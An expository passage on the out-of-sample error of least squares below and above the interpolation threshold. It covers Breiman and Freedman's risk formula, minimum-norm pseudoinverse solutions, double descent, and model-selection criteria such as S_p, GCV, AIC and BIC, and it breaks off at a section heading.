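# Prediction error of least squares below and above the interpolation threshold: from Breiman and Freedman to arbitrary dimensions

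## Least squares, the pseudoinverse and error on new data

Linear regression predicts a numerical response as a weighted sum of input variables. Least squares, the standard way to fit the weights, minimizes the sum of squared errors on the observed data. The error on new data depends heavily on how the number of variables in the fit, p, compares with the number of observations, n. The expected error on new data rises without limit as p approaches n. Past n, infinitely many weight vectors fit the data perfectly, and the expected error of the shortest one falls again as p grows. Leo Breiman and David Freedman derived the exact expected error for p below n in 1983, for Gaussian inputs. Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019) extended the result to every p in *Two models of double descent for weak features*.

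### The linear model

The response y depends on a vector x of D input variables through

y = x·β + ε,

where β holds D unknown coefficients and ε is noise with mean zero and variance σ², independent of x. An analyst has n independent observations of x and y, and fits p of the D variables while ignoring the rest. Keeping p and D apart, as Belkin, Hsu and Xu do, lets p vary while the process that generates the data stays the same.

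The inputs have mean zero and covariance matrix Σ. They are isotropic when Σ is the identity, so that every variable has variance one and no two are correlated. The variance of x·β is then the squared length of β, and the signal-to-noise ratio is that squared length divided by σ². If the inputs are also Gaussian, the variables omitted from the fit are independent of the fitted ones, so their contribution to y affects the fit exactly as extra noise would. The variance of this contribution is the sum of the squared omitted coefficients, and the residual variance is σ² plus that sum.

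### One solution or infinitely many

Put the n observations of the fitted variables into the rows of an n by p matrix X, the design matrix, and the n responses into a vector y. Least squares minimises ‖y − Xb‖² over coefficient vectors b. Setting the gradient to zero gives the normal equations,

XᵀX b = Xᵀy,

which require the residual y − Xb to be perpendicular to every column of X.

Suppose X has full rank, meaning that its rank equals the smaller of n and p. Isotropic Gaussian inputs have this property with probability one. If p ≤ n, the p by p matrix XᵀX is invertible and the normal equations have exactly one solution. If p > n, XᵀX has rank n and is not invertible. The null space of X, which contains the vectors z with Xz = 0, then has dimension p − n, and adding any such z to a solution gives another solution with the same fitted values. With 40 observations and 100 variables, the null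 space has dimension 60. Every solution in this case fits the training responses exactly, because the n rows of X are linearly independent. An exact fit to arbitrary responses first becomes possible at p = n, the interpolation threshold.

### The shortest solution

The Moore–Penrose pseudoinverse X⁺ takes the place of the inverse when X has none. For full-rank X, Lafon and Thomas (2021), in *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning*, give these expressions:

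- X⁺ = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ when p < n
- X⁺ = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹ when p > n
- X⁺ = X⁻¹ when p = n

The vector X⁺y always solves the normal equations. When p ≤ n, it is the only solution, the ordinary least-squares one. When p > n, there are infinitely many solutions, and X⁺y is the shortest. The formula for p > n begins with Xᵀ, so X⁺y is a combination of the rows of X. Any other solution has the form X⁺y + z with Xz = 0, which means that z is perpendicular to every row. By Pythagoras's theorem, ‖X⁺y + z‖² = ‖X⁺y‖² + ‖z‖², which is smallest at z = 0. The estimator β̂ = X⁺y is therefore minimum-norm least squares on both sides of the threshold.

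*From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) gives an example with one observation, with input (1, 2) and response 1, so the coefficients must satisfy b₁ + 2b₂ = 1. Since XXᵀ = 1 + 4 = 5, the pseudoinverse solution is X⁺y = (1, 2)/5 = (1/5, 2/5). The null space consists of the multiples of (2, −1), so every solution has the form (1/5, 2/5) + t(2, −1). Its squared length is 1/5 + 5t², which has its minimum, 1/5, at t = 0, the pseudoinverse solution. Putting all the weight on the first variable gives (1, 0), with squared length 1, and putting it all on the second gives (0, 1/2), with squared length 1/4.

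Unlike the predictions of ordinary least squares below the threshold, those of the shortest solution depend on the units of the variables. For example, measuring the second variable in units twice as large halves its values, so the observation becomes (1, 1) and the shortest solution becomes (1/2, 1/2). A new input of (3, 1) in the old units becomes (3, 1/2), and the prediction for it changes from 1 to 1.75. More generally, predictions above the threshold depend on Σ.

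Lafon and Thomas prove that gradient descent on the squared error, started at zero with small enough steps, reaches the same solution. Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, also describe this solution as the limit, as λ goes to zero, of ridge regression, which adds a penalty λ‖b‖² to the objective. They observe that adding columns to X generally shortens the solution, because the fit can spread its weight over more of them. Once p ≥ n, adding a column can never lengthen the solution, because the old one, with a zero coefficient on the new variable, still fits the data, so the new minimum cannot be longer.

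### Old inputs and new inputs

The training error is the average squared residual on the data used for the fit. It is zero from the interpolation threshold onwards, so it cannot be used to distinguish between fits there. The quantity of interest is the risk, the expected squared error in predicting a new response y₀ at a new random input x₀. The risk includes the noise variance σ², which no predictor can remove. The excess risk is the risk minus σ².

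Much regression theory measures something in between. In *From Fixed-X to Random-X Regression*, Rosset and Tibshirani (2017) call the setting Fixed-X when the training inputs stay the same and only the responses are new, and Random-X when the prediction inputs are new as well.

A second descent can occur only when the error is measured at new inputs. If the fitted variables include every relevant one and p ≤ n, least squares projects y onto the p-dimensional space spanned by the columns of X, and the projection retains noise of expected squared length pσ². The training error therefore averages σ²(1 − p/n), while the error against fresh responses at the same inputs averages σ²(1 + p/n). At p = n these are 0 and 2σ². Beyond p = n the Fixed-X error stays at 2σ², because any interpolating fit predicts the old response at each old input, and a new response there differs from the old one by the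 difference between two independent noise terms, which has variance 2σ². *A U-turn on Double Descent* (Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar, 2023) discusses the impossibility of a second descent at the old inputs in an appendix, and *Classical Statistical (In-Sample) Intuitions Don't Generalize Well* (Curth, 2024) makes it a main point. Curth's simulation had 100 observations, noise of standard deviation 1/2 and a response that depended on only the first 50 variables. The error at the old inputs traced a U up to p = 100 and then stayed flat, while the error at new inputs rose to a peak and then fell again.

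Rosset and Tibshirani proved that below the threshold, when X has full column rank, the Random-X error of least squares is never smaller than the error at the old inputs, averaged over the draw of those inputs. The noise must be independent of the inputs, but the inputs can have any distribution and the true function need not be linear.

### Bias and variance

Keep the case where the fitted variables carry all the signal, so that y = Xβ + ε. Then

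β̂ = X⁺Xβ + X⁺ε.

The first term is the estimate that noiseless data would have produced, and the second is the change in the estimate due to noise. At a new input x, the bias is x·(X⁺Xβ − β), and the variance is that of x·X⁺ε over the noise. The cross term in the squared error averages to zero because ε has mean zero, so the excess risk is the squared bias plus the variance, each averaged over the training inputs and the new input.

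For p ≤ n, X⁺X is the identity and the estimate is unbiased. For p > n, X⁺X projects onto the n-dimensional space spanned by the training inputs, so the estimate loses the part of β in the null space of X. In the two-variable example, if β = (1, 0) and there is no noise, the single observation at (1, 2) has response 1 and the estimate is (1/5, 2/5). The lost part, (4/5, −2/5), is perpendicular to the training input, so the prediction there is exact. At (3, 1), however, the prediction is 1 and the true value is 3.

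These definitions hold X fixed and average only over the noise, as Rosset and Tibshirani do. Some authors also average over the training inputs before computing the bias. When p > n, this moves part of the error from bias to variance, because the space the inputs span changes from sample to sample. Bias curves from different papers are therefore not always comparable.

### Why p near n is dangerous

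Any matrix X has a singular value decomposition. For full-rank X it is a sum of min(n, p) terms sₖuₖvₖᵀ, in which the uₖ are perpendicular unit vectors in the space of responses, the vₖ are perpendicular unit vectors in the space of coefficients, and the singular values sₖ are positive numbers. X stretches the direction vₖ by the factor sₖ. The pseudoinverse undoes the stretching, so it is the sum of the terms (1/sₖ)vₖuₖᵀ, and the noise part of the estimate is

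X⁺ε = Σₖ (uₖ·ε / sₖ) vₖ.

The pseudoinverse divides each component of the noise by a singular value. McKelvey (2023), in *Analysis of Interpolating Regression Models and the Double Descent Phenomenon*, gives the resulting variance of a prediction at x, which for a single response is σ² times the sum of (x·vₖ)²/sₖ². One singular value close to zero is enough to make this variance very large, unless x is perpendicular to the corresponding vₖ.

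An example with two observations is enough to show this. The first variable takes the values 1 and 1, the second 1 and 1.1, and the third 1 and −1, and we add them to the fit in that order.

| Variables fitted | Smallest singular value | Expected squared length of the noise part of β̂, divided by σ² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.41 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.049 | 421 |
| 3 | 1.41 | 0.74 |

Suppose the true coefficients are all zero and the noise in the two responses is 0.1 and −0.1. With two variables the fit has to satisfy b₁ + b₂ = 0.1 and b₁ + 1.1b₂ = −0.1, and the only solution is b₁ = 2.1, b₂ = −2. The coefficients are large and opposite in sign because the two columns are nearly parallel, and smaller ones could not produce the difference between the responses. With three variables the shortest solution is about (0.002, −0.002, 0.1). The third column helps because it points in the direction in which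 the first two have only small components. A third column of 1 and 1 would have reduced the 421 only to about 310.

Part of this pattern holds for every matrix. McKelvey uses a standard interlacing theorem for singular values to show that an extra column never raises the smallest singular value while p < n, and never lowers it once p ≥ n. So if the inverse of the smallest singular value has a peak, it is at p = n. The peak need not be high. McKelvey also constructs inputs from complex exponentials at evenly spaced frequencies, for which the columns are perpendicular and equally long up to p = n = 10, so all the singular values are equal and none comes near zero.

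With random inputs, the data matrix can be nearly singular when p = n. The first n − 1 columns leave one direction of n-dimensional space uncovered, and for isotropic Gaussian inputs, the last column's component along it is a standard normal variable, which is quite often close to zero. When n is much larger than p, the other columns leave many directions uncovered, so the last column is unlikely to lie close to their span. The same is true of the rows when p is much larger than n.

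### The mean of an inverse Gaussian matrix

Turning this picture into exact results takes one fact from random matrix theory. For p isotropic Gaussian variables and n ≥ p + 2,

E[(XᵀX)⁻¹] = I/(n − p − 1).

The matrix (XᵀX)⁻¹ has an inverse-Wishart distribution. When p is much smaller than n, its mean is close to I/n, the inverse of the mean of XᵀX, but it grows as p approaches n. With n = 40, the diagonal entries of I/n are 1/40, while those of the actual mean are 1/29 at p = 10, 1/9 at p = 30 and 1 at p = 38. At p = 39 and p = 40 the mean is infinite. Any particular sample still gives a finite inverse there, but nearly singular samples are common enough that the average diverges.

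Above the threshold, exchanging the roles of rows and columns shows that the inverse of XXᵀ has mean I/(p − n − 1) when p ≥ n + 2. Belkin, Hsu and Xu use this result. For correlated Gaussian inputs with covariance Σ and p < n − 1, Rosset and Tibshirani state that the inverse of XᵀX has mean Σ⁻¹/(n − p − 1).

How well this result holds for non-Gaussian inputs depends on their tails. Rosset and Tibshirani simulated correlated inputs with n = 100 and p = 50, and compared the variance at new inputs with the value from the Gaussian formula. The two were very close for uniformly distributed variables, but the variance was well above the formula's value for variables with a heavy-tailed t distribution on four degrees of freedom.

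### The term "double descent"

Belkin, Hsu, Ma and Mandal (2018) introduced the name "double descent" in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, usually cited in its 2019 journal version. The name describes a curve of error on new data against the number of parameters. The error first falls and then rises, as in the textbook U, peaks around the interpolation threshold, and falls again beyond it. In one demonstration, they fitted minimum-norm least squares to 10,000 images of handwritten digits, using random nonlinear functions of the pixels as the variables. With 10,000 such variables, the predictor was worthless. With more, its error dropped below the lowest value it had reached before the threshold.

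They attribute the second descent to the coefficient vector getting shorter, assuming that functions with small coefficients are smoother and that smoothness suits the problem. In a one-dimensional illustration with 10 data points, the vector's scaled length was about 695 with 40 random variables and about 159 with 4,000, and the second curve looked smoother. For linear regression with unstructured Gaussian inputs, the smoothness argument hardly applies, and the singular values explain the fall in variance without it.

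Wilson (2025) points out in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* that the double descent curve is decades older than its name. Belkin, Hsu, Ma and Mandal suggest that few statisticians noticed it because classical work mostly used a small, fixed set of variables, and because regularization hid the peak where richer models were in use. Curth considers the habit of measuring error at the training inputs at least as important. That habit cannot explain why Breiman and Freedman missed the curve, since they worked with random inputs and measured error at new ones, but they restricted their analysis to p at most n.

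## Breiman and Freedman, 1983: fewer variables than observations

Breiman and Freedman (1983), in *How Many Variables Should Be Entered in a Regression Equation?*, studied how many variables an analyst should enter from a long list of candidates. Each extra variable can explain more of the response, but it also adds a coefficient to estimate from the same n observations. The best number of variables, p, is the one with the lowest risk.

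The inputs and the noise are jointly Gaussian. The inputs may be correlated, and there may be infinitely many of them, provided that x·β has finite variance. For isotropic inputs, this means that the squared coefficients have a finite sum. The candidate models are nested: they use the first variable, the first two, and so on, in an order that does not depend on the data. No model has to contain every relevant variable. *Evaluation and selection of models for out-of-sample prediction* (Leeb, 2008) extended the analysis to models that are not nested.

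### Omitted variables as noise

Suppose the analyst enters the first p variables, and let z be the vector that holds them. Because everything is jointly Gaussian, the response splits into two independent parts,

y = z·θ + v.

Here θ holds the coefficients of the best linear prediction of y from z, and v is a mean-zero Gaussian variable, the sum of the noise ε and the part of the omitted variables' contribution that cannot be predicted from z. The variance of v is the residual variance for this choice of p, written σₚ² below. For correlated inputs, *Predictive Model Degrees of Freedom in Linear Regression* (Luan, Lee and Zhu, 2021) gives σₚ² as σ² plus the conditional variance of the omitted variables' contribution given the fitted variables.

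Correlation therefore reduces the increase in prediction error from omitting a variable. Suppose two variables have variance one, correlation 0.8 and true coefficients 1 and 1, and we fit only the first. The second variable equals 0.8 times the first plus an independent remainder of variance 0.36. The residual variance is therefore σ² + 0.36, compared with σ² + 1 if the variables were uncorrelated. The fitted coefficient estimates 1 + 0.8 = 1.8, because the first variable also predicts part of the second. This is the right coefficient for prediction, but it overstates the effect of the first variable itself.

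This step depends on the Gaussian assumption, because zero correlation implies independence for jointly Gaussian variables but not in general. If x₁ is standard normal and x₂ = (x₁² − 1)/√2, then x₂ has mean zero, variance one and no correlation with x₁, although x₁ determines it. Leaving out x₂ would add an error whose size changes with x₁, and the argument below would no longer apply.

### The risk

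With the omitted variables absorbed into v, the fit is an ordinary regression on p variables with noise variance σₚ². Put the n training values of v into a vector, also called v. Least squares then gives

θ̂ = θ + (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀv,

and the prediction error at a new input z₀ is v₀ − z₀·(θ̂ − θ). The new term v₀ is independent of z₀ and of the training data, so the expected squares of the two parts add up.

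Take isotropic inputs first. The expected square of z₀·(θ̂ − θ) is then the expected squared length of θ̂ − θ. For a given X, this vector has covariance σₚ²(XᵀX)⁻¹, and its expected squared length is the sum of the diagonal entries of that matrix. Since the mean of (XᵀX)⁻¹ is I/(n − p − 1), the sum averages σₚ²p/(n − p − 1). Adding the variance of v₀ gives

risk = σₚ² (1 + p/(n − p − 1)) = σₚ² (n − 1)/(n − p − 1) for p ≤ n − 2.

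The risk is infinite at p = n − 1 and p = n. In their paper on weak features, Belkin and colleagues credit Breiman and Freedman with this result and use it as the p ≤ n part of their formula.

The risk becomes infinite at p = n − 1, one step before the threshold, because the mean of (XᵀX)⁻¹ does. The first diagonal entry of (XᵀX)⁻¹ is the reciprocal of the squared length of the part of X's first column that is perpendicular to the other p − 1 columns. That part lies in a space of n − p + 1 dimensions. For isotropic Gaussian inputs, its squared length is therefore a sum of n − p + 1 squared independent standard normal variables, which has a chi-square distribution with n − p + 1 degrees of freedom. The reciprocal of a chi-square variable with k degrees of freedom has mean 1/(k − 2) if k is above 2, and an infinite mean if k is 1 or 2, because values near zero are then too common. Setting k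 = n − p + 1 gives a mean of 1/(n − p − 1) when p is below n − 1, and an infinite mean at p = n − 1, where k is 2. The other diagonal entries have the same mean, and the off-diagonal entries average zero by symmetry.

The table below shows how the factor that multiplies the residual variance grows for n = 40. Its last column gives the corresponding factor for a new response at the original values of the fitted variables.

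| p | New inputs: (n − 1)/(n − p − 1) | Old inputs: 1 + p/n |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.34 | 1.25 |
| 20 | 2.05 | 1.50 |
| 30 | 4.33 | 1.75 |
| 38 | 39 | 1.95 |

The two factors are close with 10 variables, but with 30, an analyst who relied on the error at the old inputs would underestimate the risk by more than half.

### Why the covariance of the inputs drops out

The factor is the same for every invertible covariance matrix Σ, because least squares below the threshold does not react to invertible linear changes of the inputs. Replace the fitted variables z by p combinations Cz, where C is an invertible matrix. The design matrix X becomes XCᵀ. Its columns span the same space as before, so the projection of the responses onto that space does not move. The coefficient vector changes from θ̂ to (Cᵀ)⁻¹θ̂, and the prediction at a new input is

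(Cz₀)·((Cᵀ)⁻¹θ̂) = z₀·θ̂,

the same number as before. Gaussian inputs with covariance Σ are linear combinations of isotropic ones, with C = Σ^(1/2), so their prediction errors have the same distribution.

For example, if two variables have correlation 0.99, their separate coefficients are hard to estimate because the data contain little information about the difference between the variables. But this difference varies just as little in new inputs, so errors in its coefficient hardly affect the predictions. This reasoning fails if the new inputs come from a population with a different correlation. It also fails above the threshold, where the shortest solution depends on the variables' units. Below the threshold, Σ affects the prediction error only by helping to determine the residual variance.

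Rosset and Tibshirani extend the result to some non-Gaussian distributions when n and p are both large. They assume inputs of the form Σ^(1/2)u, where u has independent, identically distributed entries with mean zero and variance one. As p/n approaches a value γ below 1, the variance part of the excess risk approaches σ²γ/(1 − γ), which is also the limit of the Gaussian formula. They warn that the assumption is restrictive. Multiplying by Σ^(1/2) averages the entries of u, so inputs of this form can have long tails or complicated dependence, but not both.

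### The distribution of the error

The risk is an average over training samples. Near the threshold it says little about the error an analyst is likely to get from one sample. Leeb, adapting a theorem of Breiman and Freedman, gives the full distribution. For a fixed training sample, let the conditional error be the expected squared error at a new input. Over the draw of the training sample, its distribution is that of

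σₚ² (1 + χ²ₚ / χ²ₙ₋ₚ₊₁),

where the two chi-square variables are independent and the subscripts are their degrees of freedom.

By the invariance just described, we can assume the inputs are isotropic. For a given X, the coefficient error is Gaussian with covariance σₚ²(XᵀX)⁻¹, so its squared length is distributed as σₚ² gᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹g, where g is a vector of p independent standard normal variables. We can write g as its length times a unit vector w. The squared length of g is the χ²ₚ in the numerator. The other factor is wᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹w. Since isotropic Gaussian inputs have the same distribution in every direction, this factor has the same distribution as the first diagonal entry of (XᵀX)⁻¹, which is the reciprocal of a chi-square variable with n − p + 1 degrees of freedom.

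For n = 40 and p = 10, 20 and 30, the median of the conditional error is 1.31, 1.95 and 3.84 times the residual variance, a little below the means in the table. At p = 38 the mean is 39 and the median is about 17. At p = 39 the mean is infinite, but the median is below 29.

At p = n = 40 the denominator is the square of a single standard normal variable. The median error is about 87 times the residual variance, and half of all training samples give an error between about 30 and 390 times that variance. The mean is infinite because of rare samples in which the denominator is almost zero. About one sample in twenty gives an error above 10,000 times the residual variance. The average over finitely many simulated samples is always finite, but it tends to grow with the number of samples. The height of the peak in a plot of simulated averages therefore depends on how many samples were simulated.

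Away from the threshold the conditional error stays close to its mean once n is large. Leeb derives its variance for p < n − 3,

2σₚ⁴ p(n − 1) / ((n − p − 1)²(n − p − 3)).

With n = 40 and p = 20, this gives a standard deviation of 0.50 around a mean of 2.05, both in units of the residual variance. With n = 400 and p = 200, the standard deviation is 0.14 and the mean is 2.01. An analyst with 400 observations can thus treat the risk as a fair approximation of the prediction error of their particular fit.

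### Choosing the number of variables

As p grows, the residual variance falls and the factor rises. Adding a variable to the first p lowers the risk exactly when it removes more than a fraction 1/(n − p − 1) of the current residual variance. With 40 observations, the first variable must remove more than 1/39 (2.6%) of it, and the thirty-first more than 1/9 (11%).

Belkin and colleagues use an example in which the analyst enters the variables in order of decreasing coefficient size. They call this kind of selection "prescient", because it requires knowledge that the analyst would not normally have. There are D = 100 isotropic variables and n = 40 observations. The squared coefficients are proportional to 1/j² and add up to 1, and the noise variance is 0.04. The risk formula gives these values:

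| p | Residual variance | Factor | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.040 | 1 | 1.040 |
| 5 | 0.145 | 1.15 | 0.166 |
| 10 | 0.092 | 1.34 | 0.124 |
| 14 | 0.076 | 1.56 | 0.119 |
| 20 | 0.064 | 2.05 | 0.131 |
| 30 | 0.054 | 4.33 | 0.234 |
| 38 | 0.050 | 39 | 1.942 |

The risk is lowest at p = 14. The fourteenth variable reduces the residual variance by 0.0031, just above the 0.0030 needed to lower the risk, and the fifteenth reduces it by only 0.0027. The curve is flat near its minimum, where any p from 11 to 17 gives a risk within 3% of the lowest, but it becomes steep towards the threshold. With 38 variables, the predictions are worse than always predicting zero. In this example, p = 14 still gives the lowest risk when the curve is extended beyond p = n.

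Breiman and Freedman concluded that the best p is a small fraction of n. For a fixed model with some noise, the best p/n must tend to zero as n grows. If p/n stayed at some positive value c, the risk could not fall below about σ²/(1 − c). If p instead grew more slowly than n, the regression would eventually include all the important variables while the factor 1/(1 − p/n) went to 1, and the risk would approach σ².

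The best p can shrink slowly as a share of n. Suppose the example had infinitely many variables, with squared coefficients still proportional to 1/j² and summing to 1. The best p would be 13 for 40 observations, about 64 for 400 and about 230 for 4,000, which is 33%, 16% and 6% of n.

For a given n, the best fraction p/n need not be small. Suppose the response depends on exactly 20 uncorrelated variables, with equal coefficients whose squares add up to 1, and n = 40 and σ² = 0.04 as before. Entering each variable lowers the risk, so the best p is 20, half of n, with a risk of 0.082. If the same total is spread evenly over 100 variables, the first removes only 0.01 from a residual variance of 1.04. To lower the risk, it would have to remove more than 1/39 of that variance, and each later variable would have to remove a larger fraction of what remains. The best choice below the threshold is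 therefore to enter none.

### The S_p criterion

The analyst does not know the residual variance and so cannot compute these curves. The residual sum of squares, RSS, provides an estimate. Least squares with p variables leaves the part of v that is perpendicular to the columns of X, and this part lies in a space of n − p dimensions. RSS is therefore distributed as σₚ² times a chi-square variable with n − p degrees of freedom, and its mean is (n − p)σₚ². Dividing by n − p gives an unbiased estimate of the residual variance, and multiplying by the known factor gives an unbiased estimate of the risk:

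S_p = RSS (n − 1) / ((n − p)(n − p − 1)).

The formula uses only n, p and RSS, so it can be computed without knowing the true coefficients, the noise variance or the covariance of the inputs. Luan and colleagues show that this is the statistic Breiman and Freedman wrote as the estimated residual variance times 1 + p/(n − p − 1).

In the example with ordered coefficients, the training error RSS/n averages 0.049 at p = 14 and 0.013 at p = 30, so choosing by training error would favour the larger model. S_p averages 0.119 and 0.234, which are the true risks. A single value of S_p is noisy, however. At p = 14 its standard deviation is 28% of its mean, much more than the differences in risk between neighbouring values of p. Comparisons between nested models are less noisy than this suggests, because their residual sums of squares come from the same data and rise and fall together.

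Part of the noise in S_p comes from estimating the residual variance. Rosset and Tibshirani compare S_p with a criterion for the case where σ² is known and the model omits nothing. In the limit of large n and p, the variance of S_p is 1/(1 − γ)⁴ times that of this criterion, or 16 times at p = n/2.

S_p is older than the 1983 paper. Rosset and Tibshirani trace estimates of this type from Stein (1960) and Tukey (1967) through Hocking (1976) and Thompson (1978). Tian, Hurvich and Simonoff (2020), in *Selection of Regression Models under Linear Restrictions for Fixed and Random Designs*, note that Hocking credited the criterion to Sclove (1969). Psychologists had studied how accurately a fitted equation predicts new cases even earlier, and Tipton (2026), in *Designing for Prediction*, lists formulas for this accuracy from 1950 onwards.

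Breiman and Freedman justified using S_p to choose p by proving that the rule is asymptotically optimal. As the number of variables grows, an analyst who picks the p with the smallest S_p does as well, in the limit, as one who knows the best p. The proof covers nested models, in which variables enter in a fixed order. Searching among many subsets is harder, since the smallest of many noisy estimates is likely to be too low by chance.

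### Many candidate models

Leeb took up this harder problem, in which the candidate models use arbitrary subsets of the variables, there may be far more candidates than observations, and the number of variables in a good model may be a sizeable fraction of n. The chi-square results for a single model still apply, because relabelling the variables turns any subset into the first p.

The new part is a bound that holds for all candidates together. Leeb first bounds the probability that a close relative of S_p differs from the conditional error of one model by more than a given amount, and then adds up these probabilities over all the models. If M is the number of models and r the largest p/n among them, the worst difference is of the order of

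√( log(M + 1) / (n(1 − r)³) ),

as long as this quantity tends to zero. Only the logarithm of M enters, so the number of models can be much larger than n. All 2ⁿ subsets of n variables would still be too many. The result holds for S_p and also for generalized cross-validation, GCV, which equals n·RSS/(n − p)² and is nearly the same as S_p in practice. It requires an upper limit on the variance of the response but no assumption that the coefficients decay at any particular rate.

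These bounds are conservative. For a single model with p = n/2 and residual variance 1, the simplest bound on the probability of errors of 0.5 exceeds 1 at n = 1,000, so it gives no information. At n = 10,000 the bound is 0.2%. But the standard deviation of the conditional error is only 0.09 even at n = 1,000.

Leeb also shows why other popular criteria mislead when p/n is not small. The Akaike information criterion (AIC), its small-sample correction (AICc), the final prediction error (FPE) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) all multiply RSS by some function of n and p. Each can therefore be written as GCV times a multiplier, and GCV is close to the true error. A good estimate of the error would need a multiplier near 1. Leeb's formulas give these multipliers for n = 700:

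| Criterion | p/n = 0.1 | p/n = 0.5 | p/n = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIC | 0.99 | 0.68 | 0.06 |
| FPE | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.19 |
| AICc | 1.02 | 1.88 | about 1.1 million |
| BIC | 1.56 | 6.61 | 3.64 |

If two models have the same true error, one with 70 variables and one with 350, AIC scores the larger one about 30% better, while BIC scores it about four times worse. When p is much smaller than n, all the multipliers are close to 1 and the choice of criterion matters less. Leeb points out that AIC and BIC were not primarily designed to estimate the error at new inputs. AIC comes from an estimate of how well the fitted distribution matches the true one at the old inputs, and BIC comes from an approximation to the posterior probability of a model.

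Leeb ran three simulations, all with a signal-to-noise ratio of 25:

- **Ordered coefficients.** There were 700 observations and 601 nested models with up to 600 variables, in roughly decreasing order of coefficient size. GCV followed the true error closely, and the model it selected was almost the best one. BIC chose badly.
- **A few groups of large coefficients.** There were 1,300 observations and 1,000 relevant variables in 20 blocks of 50. Including or excluding whole blocks gives 2²⁰ models, more than a million, which Leeb searched by removing one block at a time. The model with the smallest GCV performed about as well as the best candidate, but GCV was somewhat too low for the larger models.
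- **No such groups.** The sizes were the same, but the large coefficients were not concentrated in a few blocks, and the model with all 1,000 variables was the best. AIC and FPE did very well here, since they favour large models. GCV did slightly worse, and BIC and AICc did badly.

Only GCV gave a reasonable estimate of the true error in all three. Leeb repeated them with normal, exponential and two-valued distributions for the inputs and for the noise, and the plots for all nine combinations looked the same. These distributions all have moderate tails and the inputs were independent, so the check does not cover the heavy-tailed inputs for which Rosset and Tibshirani found that the Gaussian formula was too low.

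### When the data also choose the variables

Breiman and Spector (1992), in *Submodel Selection and Evaluation in Regression. The X-Random Case*, judged criteria of this kind much less favourably. They simulated 40 correlated variables with 60 or 160 observations and noise variance 1. They started with all 40 variables and deleted one at a time, using the data to choose each deletion. They measured the "model error", n times the excess risk.

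For the full model with 60 observations and Gaussian inputs, the risk formula gives a model error of 60 × 40/19, or about 126, close to the simulated value of around 120. The corresponding figure for the old inputs is 40. For lognormal inputs, which are skewed and long-tailed, the model error was above 300. With Gaussian inputs, smaller models did far better than the full model. Even when 21 variables had nonzero coefficients, the best models contained only four to six variables with 60 observations, and nine to eleven with 160.

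Breiman and Spector ran a shortcut version of cross-validation instead of S_p, expecting the two to give nearly the same values for Gaussian inputs. Cross-validation estimates the error by predicting observations left out of the fit. The shortcut leaves out one observation at a time but keeps the subsets of variables chosen with all the data. In the case with 15 nonzero coefficients and 60 observations, it selected 15 variables on average, while the best number averaged 4.5. It estimated the model error of its choices at −7.6. The true value was 83, compared with an average of 32 for the best available models. Ten-fold cross-validation, which leaves out a tenth of the data at a time and repeats the whole variable-deletion process on the rest, selected 4.7 variables on average. It estimated the error at 37, and the true value was 43.

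The contrast with Leeb's results is largely due to the number of models relative to the data. Leeb's bound requires the logarithm of the number of models to be small compared with n(1 − r)³. For all subsets of 40 variables and 60 observations, the logarithm is 27.7 and n(1 − r)³ is 2.2, so the bound gives no useful guarantee. For Leeb's million models the figures are 13.9 and 16. The logarithm is still not small by comparison, and GCV was too low for the larger models. Leeb attributes this to the search, which at each step drops the block whose removal increases RSS the least and so keeps variables that happened to fit the noise. In the simulations of Breiman and Spector, the same bias was large enough to ruin the choice of model. S_p is reliable when the order of the variables does not depend on the data, or when the search is small for the amount of data. Otherwise the analyst has to repeat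 the search inside the error estimate, as ten-fold cross-validation does.

Tian and colleagues raise a different objection, which is that estimating the error well and choosing a good model are separate goals. In their simulations, AICc and a version of it for random inputs selected smaller models than S_p or cross-validation did, and those models predicted better. A plausible explanation is that the heavier penalty in AICc protects against selecting models whose RSS is low by chance. The heavier penalty is harmful when the best model is very large, as in Leeb's third simulation.

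### The formula in 2026

Researchers still use the 1983 formula and related ones to decide how much data a prediction problem needs. *Teacher Supervision, Fixed Representations and Calibration* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) applies it to a linear predictor trained on a fixed, reduced set of features, a simple model of a classifier built on a pretrained model with frozen weights. Reducing d variables to r lowers the risk exactly when the variance of the lost signal is below σ²(d − r)/(n − d − 1). With 40 observations, the limit for cutting 30 variables to 10 is 2.2σ², so the cut lowers the risk even if the lost signal has twice the variance of the noise. With 400 observations, the limit drops to 0.054σ². The paper's simulations agree with the formulas for Gaussian inputs, but with heavy-tailed inputs and small samples the true risk is higher than the formulas predict.

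Tipton addresses this weakness in sample-size planning for the social sciences. The classical formulas assume Gaussian predictors and use only n and p to describe a study. Tipton uses the leverage of each observation, which measures how strongly its response affects its own fitted value. Leaving an observation with leverage h out of the fit adds σ²h/(1 − h) to the expected squared error of its prediction. This term grows quickly as h approaches 1, so a few extreme observations can raise the average error considerably.

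Tipton's formulas convert this into the minimum share of the response's variance that the predictors must explain for least squares to predict better than the sample mean. With 100 observations and 10 predictors, the minimum is about 12% if leverage is evenly spread. With the same n and p, it rises to about 19% for a design Tipton examines in which the predictors are skewed and correlated.

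## Physicists and pattern recognition researchers, 1989 to 1998: both sides of the threshold in the large-size limit

Breiman and Freedman's analysis stopped at p = n. Over the next fifteen years, physicists and pattern recognition researchers who were studying neural networks and classifiers worked out what happens on both sides of that point. The physicists' conference papers discussed below do not cite the 1983 theorem.

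They also studied how the error changed as the number of observations n grew with p fixed, rather than how to choose p for a given data set. A plot of error against n is called a learning curve. The physicists measured the amount of data by the ratio α = n/p, the reciprocal of the aspect ratio γ, and let n and p grow together with α fixed. The interpolation threshold is at α = 1, and variables outnumber observations when α < 1.

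### The pseudoinverse as a learning rule

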